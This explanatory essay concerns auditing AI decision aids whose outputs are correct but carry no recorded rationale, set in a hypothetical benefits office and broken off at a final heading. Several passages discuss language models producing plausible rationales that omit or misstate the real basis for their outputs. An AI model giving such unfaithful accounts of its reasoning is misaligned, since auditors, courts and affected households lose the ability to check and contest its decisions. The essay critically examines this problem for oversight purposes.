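# Auditing AI decision aids when the output is correct but no rationale was recorded

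## What a correct output without a recorded rationale is

An AI decision aid is an AI system whose output a person or organisation uses in making a decision. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and public bodies use them to sort claims. Auditors, inspectors and courts reviewing a decision aid sometimes find that it gave the right answer but nothing on file shows why. How much that matters depends on what the reviewer set out to check, which rules govern the decision, and what other evidence about the system exists.

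In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a tool that reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker then sends out the decision. The tool handles 20,000 claims a year and recommends refusing 3,000 of them. An auditor draws 300 of the year's recommendations at random, works each claim through the benefit rules herself, and finds every recommendation correct. Each of the 300 files contains the claim form, the recommendation, the date, the version of the tool and the caseworker's name, but no reason for the recommendation.

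### What the file holds

The auditor has a log, which is a record of events such as inputs, model version, time and user. A log can be complete and still contain no reason for an output. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard lists what an agency's audit logs may capture: inputs and outputs, the system version, and any modification to the system. The only rationale on the list is the one for modifying the system, so an office could log everything listed and still have no rationale for the outputs in these 300 files.

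The files lack a recorded rationale, meaning a statement of the reasons for an output, stored when the output was produced. They also don't show the basis, which is whatever in the inputs and the system actually produced the output. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose one of the refusals concerns a household whose income is above the limit, so the rules require refusal. The tool may have compared the income with the limit. Or it may have learned from past claims that households over the limit tend to use an old paper form, and now recommends refusal whenever a claim is on that form. The paper form would then be a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but is no reason for it. The recommendation is correct and the log is the same in both cases.

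Whether the refusal is a justified result is a further matter. A justified result has reasons or evidence behind it that meet the standard governing the decision. The auditor's own working shows that the household was over the limit, so a good reason for refusing it exists, even if the tool never used it. (Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record could do the same job.)

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes the same gap in general terms. Organisations usually keep the material that went into a decision and the resulting status, but they less often record who applied which rule to what material, and with what limits. Brandes separates the fidelity of a record (whether what it states about the decision is true) from the merits of the decision (whether it was right). A faithful record of a wrong decision is useful because it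 lets a reviewer find the error. The benefits office has the reverse, a correct decision with no record of how it was reached.

Brandes also makes an exception that affects how much the office has done wrong. When the mechanical application of an agreed rule settles a claim, there is no real decision to record, and an ordinary event log is enough. Many of the office's claims are presumably like that. The missing reasons would matter more where somebody had to judge, for example, whether two adults at one address form one household. But the exception holds only if the tool did apply the rule, and the auditor cannot see whether a tool that learned from past claims did so.

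*Brain API* (2026), which presents a control layer for AI agents, tests how much a bare log leaves out. It poses six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards and checks which of them a reader could answer from the record alone, without rerunning the software. A log from a checker that admits or rejects one proposed action at a time was enough to answer two of the questions, while the paper's own, fuller decision record was enough to answer all six. The perfect score means little, because the same people wrote the questions and built the fuller record. The gaps in the log are more informative, because they concern things any auditor would want to know, namely which alternatives the system had and whether anyone can reproduce the choice.

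### Three histories behind the same gap

An auditor can end up without the basis of an output for three quite different reasons, and the remedy differs with each.

The tool may have had a basis for its output that the office failed to store. Suppose it checks income, residence and household size in turn, but the supplier never had it save the result of each check. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) sketches a benefits tool that would save more. The design uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities, in which four conditions from statute feed into one eligibility outcome. It produces a trace showing which conditions the system assessed, the evidence for each assessment, and the probability it assigned to the outcome. The design doesn't prove that such a system would do well on 20,000 real claims, but it shows that a missing rationale can result from a choice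 about what to save. For the 300 old files, the office could rerun the same version of the tool on the stored claims and save the checks this time. That would yield an after-the-fact explanation, an account of an output that a method, a model or a person produces later. Brandes warns that a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation. A rerun of fixed checks on stored inputs is probably the most favourable case for such an account, because the auditor can repeat it.

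A second possibility is that the tool cannot state its basis at all. It may be a large neural network trained on past claims. Something in the claim and in the network's weights produced the refusal, so a basis exists, but the network may have no internal step that corresponds to "income above the limit", and storing more of its numbers would not supply a reason. The tool can still be audited. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable, though it adds that explainability helps a good deal. The auditor can fall back on outcome verification, which means comparing the tool's outputs with what proved to be right, or what somebody independently judged to be right, as she did with the 300. The office could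 at least record the limitation. Brandes counts an explicit statement that nobody can re-derive a decision, and why, as a proper entry in a record.

In the remaining history, the file contains a rationale, but that rationale is not the basis for the output. The 300 files are not currently like this. Suppose, though, that the office, embarrassed by the audit, added a language model that wrote a sentence such as "Household income exceeds the limit" under each refusal. Every sentence might be true, and the tool might still be basing its refusals on the paper form. The files would look much better, but the auditor would know no more about the basis than before, and she might stop looking for it.

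The new sentences lack faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it matches the actual basis for the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising, in 2020, the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation satisfying. An explanation can have either property without the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer, and can also give a convincing account that omits what actually led to its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the reasoning text a model produces before its answer can read as a valid derivation and yet omit factors that affected the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with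 Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows that the model can produce rationales but is no evidence of where the decision came from, which seems the right position for an auditor to take.

There is also no single agreed test for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model's behaviour, and notes that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures test whether the cited features are enough to support the output, while others test whether the output depends on them. For example, a tool might refuse a household that is over the income limit and has sent no proof of residence, when either ground alone would lead it to refuse. An explanation that cites only the income passes the first kind of test, because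 the income is enough to support the refusal. It fails the second, because the tool would still refuse over the missing proof if the income were within the limit. An auditor who is told that an explanation is faithful should therefore ask which measure was used before accepting the claim.

The sentence about income would be word for word the same whether the tool had read the income or the form, so it cannot help the benefits auditor work out which of next year's claims the tool will get wrong. *Follow the Norm* (2026) argues that accountability rests on the explanation an actor offers to those judging it, not on internal processes that nobody can observe. On this view, even a rationale written after the fact is usable evidence despite the mismatch, because it reveals which norms the model puts first. That may well be enough for studying how training shapes a model's priorities, which is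 the paper's subject.

A recorded rationale can also contain almost no explanation. EU law requires online platforms to explain why they restrict content, and Brandes examined 25 real statements of reasons from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule cited, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements while Brandes checked the coding. Still, an auditor who only counted filled-in reason fields would have passed most of these statements.

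### The tool's output and the caseworker's decision

So far, "the refusal" has meant both the tool's output, which is a recommendation, and the decision that the caseworker sends to the household. Each may need its own reasons, and the reasons for one do not explain the other. A caseworker who read the payslips and saw that the income was too high has a good reason for the decision but knows nothing about why the tool recommended refusal.

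The auditor's result covers only the recommendations. A caseworker may have overruled some of the 300, and where the recommendation was correct, the decision was then wrong. Caseworkers in public services do sometimes depart from recommendations. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where households answer a questionnaire and receive a vulnerability score. Such scores often inform caseworkers' decisions without settling them, and in the study's data the official scores did not predict very well what help each household received.

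The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the office's caseworkers click through whatever the tool recommends, the decision has no basis of its own and is separate from the output only formally. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar case under data protection law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The Court held that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.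 It added that the lender generally could not explain the score because it does not have the information. A benefits office that buys its tool from a supplier may be in the same position as the lender.

The wording of the EU's AI Act distinguishes a system's output from a decision based on it. Under *Article 86*, whose official text is published by the AI Act Service Desk, certain people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The office's 300 files would not help explain either, beyond showing that the tool had made a recommendation.

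Keeping the two apart also matters for testing. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) argues that estimating a language model's reliability requires recording each contribution as the model produced it, before any other component acts on it. If the office had stored only final decisions, caseworkers' corrections would have hidden the tool's errors, and the auditor would have credited the tool with the caseworkers' work.

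### What an audit is, and what one right answer is worth

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the basic text of the international body of national audit offices, describes an audit as systematically gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether something meets established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for the matter being audited, and the intended users of the report. In the example, the benefits office is the responsible party, and the user might be a parliamentary committee.

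The result depends on the auditor's criterion. The office passes on all 300 files if the criterion is that recommendations follow the benefit rules, but every refusal in the sample fails if the criterion is that each refusal has a reason on file. Both findings are true, and a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea of the office. INTOSAI therefore wants the criteria made available to users. It also holds that no audit gives absolute assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of an audit report for AI companies: the report should state its level of assurance and the conditions under which its conclusion is valid.

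*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that assessed AI systems as integrated wholes. It found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their evaluation criteria varied significantly. Anyone relying on an AI audit should therefore find out who conducted it and what criteria they used.

To call a recommendation right, the auditor also needs an independently established reference answer to compare it with. Hers came from working through the benefit rules. That method is reliable where the rules leave no room for judgement and less so where they do. In St. Louis, a researcher would get different results depending on whether they marked a system against the official scores or against what caseworkers did. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* gives the general rule that a reliability estimate is only as good as its reference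 and the inputs behind it. It cites an older study of the language model GPT-4, in which a plan-checking program found 40 of 100 single-attempt plans valid. The resulting reliability estimate of 0.40 applies only to those problems and that checker.

The tool recommends granting 17,000 of 20,000 claims. If all its recommendations are correct, a tool that granted every claim without reading it would be right 85% of the time, so one correct output drawn at random barely distinguishes a careful tool from one that grants everything. Three hundred correct outputs distinguish them far better, because granting everything would have been wrong for the refusals among them.

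A tool that gives the right answer on a claim may give a wrong one when run again on the same claim. A conventional classifier will normally repeat its answer, but a language model may not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the system always gets it right or always gets it wrong, because the measure concerns repetition, not accuracy. A task the system gets right nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one it gets right half the time scores 0. An auditor who sees one run of the nine-in-ten case will usually see a correct answer and no sign of the inconsistency. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper reports that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a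 broader quantity that also covers how systems cope with changed conditions and whether their confidence tracks their success. These results are for agents, which carry out sequences of actions, and a tool that returns "grant" or "refuse" has fewer ways to vary.

The St. Louis study is closer to the benefits office case. Pokharel and colleagues had language models rank real households by priority for help, and the rankings differed markedly between runs and between models. To protect confidentiality, they used only models they could run locally in 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

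A tool that behaves consistently can also fail if the conditions that made its answers right change. Suppose the office's tool does rely on the paper form to decide which claims to refuse, and the office abolishes paper forms next spring. The same version that was right on all 300 claims would then lack the cue it used for refusals, and no one could have foreseen the problem from the 300 files.

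## Whether a good track record can justify an output nobody can explain

The benefits auditor has found 300 correct recommendations and no recorded reasons. She might take the correct answers as grounds for trusting the next recommendation, or she might hold that no number of correct answers is a reason to refuse a particular household. Philosophers have argued about the general problem since Plato, and some have recently applied the argument to AI, mostly in medicine.

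### From the road to Larisa to reliable processes

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. Both guides get travellers there, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always succeed, while a man with right opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man whose opinion is always right will always succeed too. He suggests that knowledge adds permanence. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down, and says that reasoning about causes ties an opinion down.

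The benefits tool's correct answers would be untied in this sense if they depended on the paper form. On this view, a reason adds little to an output that is correct today, but it matters for next year's outputs.

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) attacked that definition with examples. In one, partly reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem* (2011), Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists came to agree that Gettier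 had refuted the definition.

The same thing can happen in a benefits office that does record its reasons. Suppose someone has misfiled a neighbour's payslips under a household's name. The caseworker sees an income over the limit and records that as the reason for refusal. Nobody looked at the household's own income, which is also over the limit. The refusal is correct only by luck, even though the recorded reason looks good. Requiring a reason for every decision doesn't rule out this kind of luck.

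In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot state a reason for it. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view is known as reliabilism. In one of his cases, a believer has long since forgotten the good evidence on which a belief was originally based. Goldman holds that the belief is still justified, even though the believer may be unable to defend it. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

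Goldman asks only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it produces mostly true outputs from true inputs, because reasoning can't be expected to yield truths from false premises. The benefits tool can't be expected to do better. If a household understates its income, the tool may wrongly recommend a grant without any fault in its processing. Goldman also requires the starting beliefs to be justified, so a good record for the tool doesn't make up for claim forms that nobody checks.

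Strictly, Goldman's theory is about people. The relevant belief is the caseworker's belief that the household isn't entitled, and the tool is one of its causes. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so treating software as the reliable process extends his theory.

Goldman also distinguished two kinds of justification, which helps to describe what the auditor has found. Suppose a caseworker has read payslips showing an income over the limit, but refuses the claim out of habit because the screen recommends it. She is justified *ex ante* because she could have reached her belief in a good way from what she already knew. Whether her actual belief is justified *ex post* depends on how she reached it, which was by trusting the tool. By working through the rules, the auditor shows that there was a good way to reach the refusal. The tool's track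 record is evidence about whether trusting it was also a good way.

### The reliable clairvoyant

Theories like Goldman's are called externalist because they allow a belief to be justified by something the believer is unaware of. Laurence BonJour criticised them in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), and his best-known counterexample concerns a man called Norman. In the version quoted in Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (2006), Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it isn't, because Norman has no reason to think it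 true.

Goldman had already considered a related difficulty. Jones has genuine memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him they are fabrications. He goes on believing them anyway. Goldman agrees that Jones isn't justified, and adds a condition: roughly, the believer must not be neglecting another reliable process, such as properly weighing evidence he already has, that would have led him to drop the belief. Under this condition, if the benefits office holds records of many successful appeals against the tool's refusals and nobody has looked at them, its staff aren't justified in trusting the tool, even if it is reliable. It is less clear that the condition deals with Norman, who has no contrary evidence to neglect.

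Zalabardo questions the intuition itself. Many people are convinced that clairvoyance is impossible, and that conviction may still influence their judgment of Norman when they are told to suppose otherwise. He grants that ordinary cases may mislead in the other direction. When Alicia sees a train approaching, we readily say that she knows it is coming, perhaps because we assume she also has good reason to trust her eyes. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several later reliabilist answers unsuccessful and offers another based on higher-order defeat, in which a belief loses its justification because of something about how the believer came to hold it. Philosophers are unlikely to settle the dispute before auditors have to decide how to treat unexplained outputs.

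The auditor may not need to settle this debate. Goldman remarks in a footnote that if people learned from experience that wishful thinking was reliable in their world, and relied on that finding, their beliefs would be justified without difficulty. If Norman wrote down 300 of his hunches, checked them and found every one correct, he still wouldn't know how he does it, but he would have an ordinary reason to trust the next one. The audit has put the benefits office in the same position. Whoever is right about externalism, the office now has some evidence for relying on the tool, at least while conditions stay the same.

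Goldman and BonJour would still disagree about the decisions that went out before the audit. On Goldman's view, the caseworkers' beliefs could have been justified, because the tool may have been reliable all along. On BonJour's view they were not, because nobody in the office had evidence of its reliability at the time, and a later audit cannot change that.

### Which track record counts

Goldman saw another problem with his theory and left it unsolved. Any belief results from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and the description affects how reliable the process appears. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one case, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) counts this "generality problem" among the three most important that the theory faces,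 because nobody can assess whether a belief is justified without first identifying the process behind it.

Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 100 of the year's 20,000 claims and makes no other errors. Its recommendations are then right 99.5% of the time, but one in 30 of its 3,000 refusals is wrong. The error rate might be higher still for refusals of households with two adults at one address. The same refused household could fall into all three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which concerns a method across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one in question. Local reliability matters more to a refused household. No formula picks out the right group, but the auditor should at least report refusals separately from grants. She should also state that a random sample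 of 300 claims will contain only about 45 refusals.

The description also has to cover the version of the tool. If the supplier replaces the model, it is debatable whether the old record still applies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that more capable AI agents were only slightly more reliable, which is a reason not to assume that a new version will be at least as dependable as the old one.

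### Accuracy against explanation

The case for relying on tested results is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If a hospital turns down the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it, it will misdiagnose some patients it could have diagnosed correctly.

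Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for medical AI. On this view, evidence from outside an algorithm can show that it is reliable, and its reliability justifies believing its results even if no human can follow its workings. They are sceptical of the usual alternative, which is to add a second algorithm that shows what influenced the first one's output, for example as a heatmap or a decision tree. They argue that the doctor then has to trust the second algorithm to represent the first correctly, though it may be just as opaque and may leave out variables that mattered.

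This is a good argument against taking an explanation on trust, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. They say the second algorithm would itself have to be transparent before anyone could rely on it, but a reliabilist has no obvious reason to demand that. If the second algorithm attributes a refusal to income, the auditor can change the income and see whether the recommendation changes. An algorithm that passed many such tests would have its own track record, which should count in its favour by Durán and Jongsma's standard. Until someone has run such tests on the system in question, though, its explanations are weak evidence.

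The argument is even weaker against models that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma mention Rudin's suggestion to exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive practices such as medicine. A short list of rules or a table of points needs no second algorithm to explain it, because the reader can see exactly what produces the output. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. But a doctor who cannot follow a system's output may ignore a correct warning or accept a mistaken one, so the more accurate system doesn't always lead to better treatment.

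One well-known neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals typically sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. A defender of testing can fairly reply that the developers had tested the network as a predictor of deaths under existing care, and that deciding whom to admit needs its own test. But somebody has to notice that the tasks differ, and a readable model makes that much easier.

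The medical argument doesn't apply well to the benefits office. Doctors accept unexplained success because often nobody knows the mechanism, but the benefit rules are known because people wrote them. Where those rules settle a claim mechanically, a tool that checked income, residence and household size in turn could give both the right answer and the reason for it, and the office should have to justify buying any other kind. The medical argument would be more persuasive for a tool that picks out payslips likely to be forged, because no rule defines what a forgery looks like and experienced staff may be unable to explain how they spot one.

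Durán and Jongsma consider justified belief in a result necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to be justified in acting on it, so they don't claim that reliability settles what anyone should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, draw attention to this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their commentators' most prominent shared worry was about the merits of computational reliabilism, especially as an alternative to transparency. Similarly, the benefits office's record may justify the belief that a household is over the limit, but the office may still owe that household something more.

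### What reasons are for

What an office owes beyond a good track record depends on what reasons are supposed to do. Reasons can help it catch errors, let people contest decisions, show that a decision was lawful, make sure that like cases are treated alike, and help staff learn. A track record can serve some of these purposes.

A good track record is least helpful for finding individual errors. If the tool wrongly refuses 100 households a year, the office can predict that number from a good estimate of the error rate, but it can't identify the households. The auditor's clean sample doesn't even rule out an error rate that high, since a tool that is wrong on one claim in 200 has better than a one-in-five chance of getting 300 random claims all right. A specific reason on each file would help more. A caseworker can compare "monthly income 2,150, limit 2,000" with the payslips in a minute.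 Even if a language model wrote the reason afterwards and the tool actually went by the paper form, the caseworker can still check the claim about the household. This check exposes a wrong decision, but not what is wrong with the tool.

But testing can catch errors that a review of the reasons can miss. Suppose someone had loaded last year's income limit into the tool. Every affected file could contain a clear and faithful reason that was legally wrong, and a reviewer who only read the reasons might approve them all. An auditor who recalculated the claims with the current limit would find the mistake as soon as her sample included a household with an income between the two limits.

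The track record is close to useless to a household that wants to contest a refusal. The household needs to know what income the office thinks it has, so it can produce the payslip that shows otherwise. A 99.5% accuracy rate gives it nothing to dispute, and may make its position worse if whoever hears the appeal starts by assuming that the tool is probably right. The office could offer to have a caseworker decide any refused claim afresh. That would be a real remedy, but it works by producing a reason for that household, and it helps only households that suspect a mistake and ask.

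A good track record only partly settles whether a decision was lawful. Whether the law requires reasons even for a correct decision varies, but lawfulness also depends on whether the office used only grounds that the law permits. Correct outcomes show that the decisions agree with the benefit rules, but not that the tool ignored nationality, for example. If nationality correlated with income in past claims, a tool that relied on nationality could give many correct answers, as could one that relied on the paper form.

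A track record is much better at showing that the office treats like cases alike, at least where the rules leave no room for judgement. If the rules settle each claim and every recommendation is correct, households in the same position get the same answer, however the tool works. But some claims allow more than one defensible answer. For example, the tool might treat one pair of adults as a single household and another pair as two, even though the adults in each pair share an address and a kitchen but keep separate bank accounts. An auditor who checks only whether each answer is defensible may pass both. She can compare similar claims without recorded reasons, but she has to decide for herself which similarities matter. A recorded reason would show her what the office thought distinguished the two pairs.

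The office can also learn some things from outcomes alone, such as which of two tools makes fewer mistakes or whether accuracy fell after an update. Socrates describes a limit to this kind of success in *Meno*, where he says that the great statesmen of Athens could not make others like themselves because their achievements didn't come from knowledge. Suppose parliament raises the income limit. If the tool compares income with a stored limit, the office changes one number. But if it learned its refusals from past claims, the office needs to train it on new examples, which won't exist until caseworkers have decided enough claims under the new limit.

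## When the law requires reasons even for a right decision

One refusal in the auditor's sample went to a household with a monthly income of 2,150, when the limit was 2,000. The rules required the office to refuse, but there is no reason on file.

Whether that gap is a legal defect depends on the governing law. In some places a court can set aside a correct refusal because the office never justified it. Elsewhere the household only has a right to ask for an explanation, and the office breaks the law only if it can't give one. Some laws require only a stated reason that supports the decision, even if something else produced it, while others require the statement to describe how the decision was actually made. Even when a court finds a defect, it may let the refusal stand if the household would have lost anyway.

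### Canada: justifiable is not enough

The leading Canadian case is *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019), about the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by court staff, seven judges set out a new approach to reviewing administrative decisions, while two others wanted courts to defer more to officials. Under the new approach, a court normally asks whether a decision was reasonable. It starts with the official's reasons and looks for a coherent chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law.

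Paragraph 86 of the judgment, which caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces, is the important one for the benefits office. Where the law requires reasons, the official must have justified the decision through those reasons, and a justifiable outcome alone isn't enough. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov* quotes another sentence from the same paragraph, under which an otherwise reasonable outcome "cannot stand if it was reached on an improper basis". The auditor's own working shows that the refusal was justifiable, but it can't show that the office justified it.

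The Federal Court of Appeal applied this strictly in *Canadian Nuclear Laboratories Ltd. v Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). The environment minister had given the company a permit to build a disposal facility for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, where protected species would lose some of their habitat to construction. Under the Species at Risk Act, the minister first had to form the opinion that the plan was the best solution after all reasonable alternatives had been considered. Kebaowek First Nation and several environmental organisations challenged the permit.

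The minister had written no formal reasons, and the law did not require any, so the judges looked for the reasoning in the surrounding documents. These included a decision memorandum, a science review, the permit and a public letter. McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to ‘Reasons First’* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, explains that the documents gave no insight into how the minister had interpreted the test, which nobody had interpreted before. A civil servant later swore an affidavit, but the court would not rely on it because such affidavits can amount to new reasons for an old decision, which Canadian judges call bootstrapping.

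The lower court had also ruled against the permit, but the appeal judges rejected its approach. It had examined for itself whether the minister had considered the right alternatives, while the appeal judges thought that interpreting the test was the minister's task. They accepted that one could guess why the chosen site might have been defensible, but wrote that "it is not the court's job to craft coherent reasons for administrative decisions" and sent the matter back for a new decision. Persaud, in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, counts this result as a gain for several species at risk. The gain may be temporary, since the court's reasoning leaves the minister free to issue the same permit with proper reasons.

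Under the ruling, the benefits office can't use the most obvious repair, which is to give the court the auditor's working and adopt it as the office's reasons. The ruling also shows that even an office with no statutory duty to write formal reasons must keep a record that lets a judge follow the decision.

How much justification a court expects depends partly on what is at stake. In *Pepa v. Canada* (2025), Dorinela Pepa arrived with a permanent resident visa as her father's dependent child and told the immigration officer that she had recently married. By the time her case was heard, the visa had expired. The Immigration and Refugee Board ordered her removal, which barred her from Canada for five years. Its appeal division then declined to hear her appeal because the law allowed appeals only from someone who "holds" a visa, and hers was no longer valid when the Board issued the order.

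By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court found the appeal division's decision unreasonable. Torys' *Don't just do it—justify it!* (2025) describes three failures of justification. The appeal division hadn't explained why its precedents applied to Pepa's situation, hadn't reconciled its interpretation with the text, context and purpose of the statute, and hadn't dealt adequately with the effect on Pepa, whose family now lived in Canada. Particularly harsh consequences call for a fuller justification. Losing a benefit can be harsh, so a benefits office probably shouldn't expect its reasons to be held to a light standard.

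A court that finds a decision unreasonable normally sends it back to the decision-maker. The majority in *Pepa* did not send back the question of interpretation, because it saw only one reasonable reading of the statute. Justice Rowe objected that if a court settled the point itself, it might cause problems in the legislative scheme that the specialist body would have foreseen. The majority's exception helped Pepa, but it could also help an office that had only one lawful answer open to it. It would affect only the remedy, because the court would already have found the decision unreasonable.

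### Working notes and the official's real thinking

Canadian courts have been much less interested in what went on behind the stated reasons. The best examples concern Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process applications. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, report that the department describes it as an Excel-based tool that displays file information more conveniently, uses no AI for decision-making and doesn't recommend decisions. But it offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant.

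In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), an officer had refused a study permit and a related visa with the help of Chinook software, and the applicants wanted to see more of what the software had produced. Justice Battista held that the record for the court didn't need to include the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet or the risk indicators. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, quotes his view that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to an assessment of the reasons. The spreadsheet only organised information, nearly all of which was held elsewhere. The officer testified that she didn't know what the risk indicators were, and the file showed that the system had flagged none.

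The applicants still won, solely because the officer's stated reasons for the refusal didn't answer the evidence in the application. The officer had written that the course made little sense for a self-employed 38-year-old, although the application explained in detail how it fitted the applicant's education, work and business plans.

Challenges to the tool itself have done badly. In *Haghshenas* (2023) the court held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable, and in *Raja* (2023) the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused anyone to overlook a key consideration. The applicant won in *Safarian* (2023), where the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond didn't regard boilerplate as improper in itself, but he had to be satisfied that someone had considered the facts, and the reasons were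 illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023) he added that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

Applicants must therefore connect the tool to an error in their own case, even though the material that might reveal the connection may be outside the record or no longer exist. Justice Battista warned that systematically deleting what such software generates is not best practice. Administrative Law Matters concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and statutory reform instead.

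An auditor may be able to examine evidence that an applicant can't. If she established that the benefits tool had relied on nationality, for example, a household could argue that the office had reached a reasonable outcome on an improper basis. Without such evidence, the tool's basis being unknown would probably not be enough to overturn a refusal in Canada.

### Reasons written by a language model

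The office could start having a language model draft a paragraph of reasons for each refusal before the letter goes out, but Canadian lawyers disagree about whether such a paragraph could satisfy *Vavilov*. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, describes an earlier consensus that AI could not meet the standard, because it couldn't give reasons and nobody could interpret its workings. Recent experiments have weakened the first point, since language models produced persuasive and legally grounded reasons when researchers gave them the parties' submissions and the relevant legal materials.

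One view is that the decision remains unreasonable because its true basis is an opaque technical process that the written reasons don't describe. The other view is that *Vavilov* concerns how cogent the stated reasons are, regardless of how they were produced. The article supports the second view, provided the reasons meet the standard that applies to human decision-makers.

*Mehrara* gives that view some support. A judge who considers an officer's actual thoughts marginal has little ground for insisting on a model's actual reasoning. Human officials can also decide on instinct and write respectable reasons afterwards, and courts review those written reasons.

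The view that generated reasons can be acceptable is plausible, but it must allow for evidence that the decision really rested on something else. Judges also read an officer's reasons as a sign that the officer considered the evidence, and a well-written paragraph is a much weaker sign of this if a model can write an equally good one for granting a claim and for refusing it. And if only the stated reasons counted, the sentence in *Vavilov* about an improper basis would have very little effect.

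The benefits office would also be a harder case than the article's main case, in which generative AI makes the decision. In the office, one system would make the recommendation and another would write the explanation, so a paragraph could give a good legal reason for a refusal and still have no connection to the recommendation. A caseworker who checked the income and adopted the paragraph would at least have made it the reason for her own decision.

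The question of timing is simpler than that of authorship. If the office had the model write paragraphs for the 300 old files now, those paragraphs would face the same objection that defeated the civil servant's affidavit, even if they were all true.

### When the outcome would have been the same

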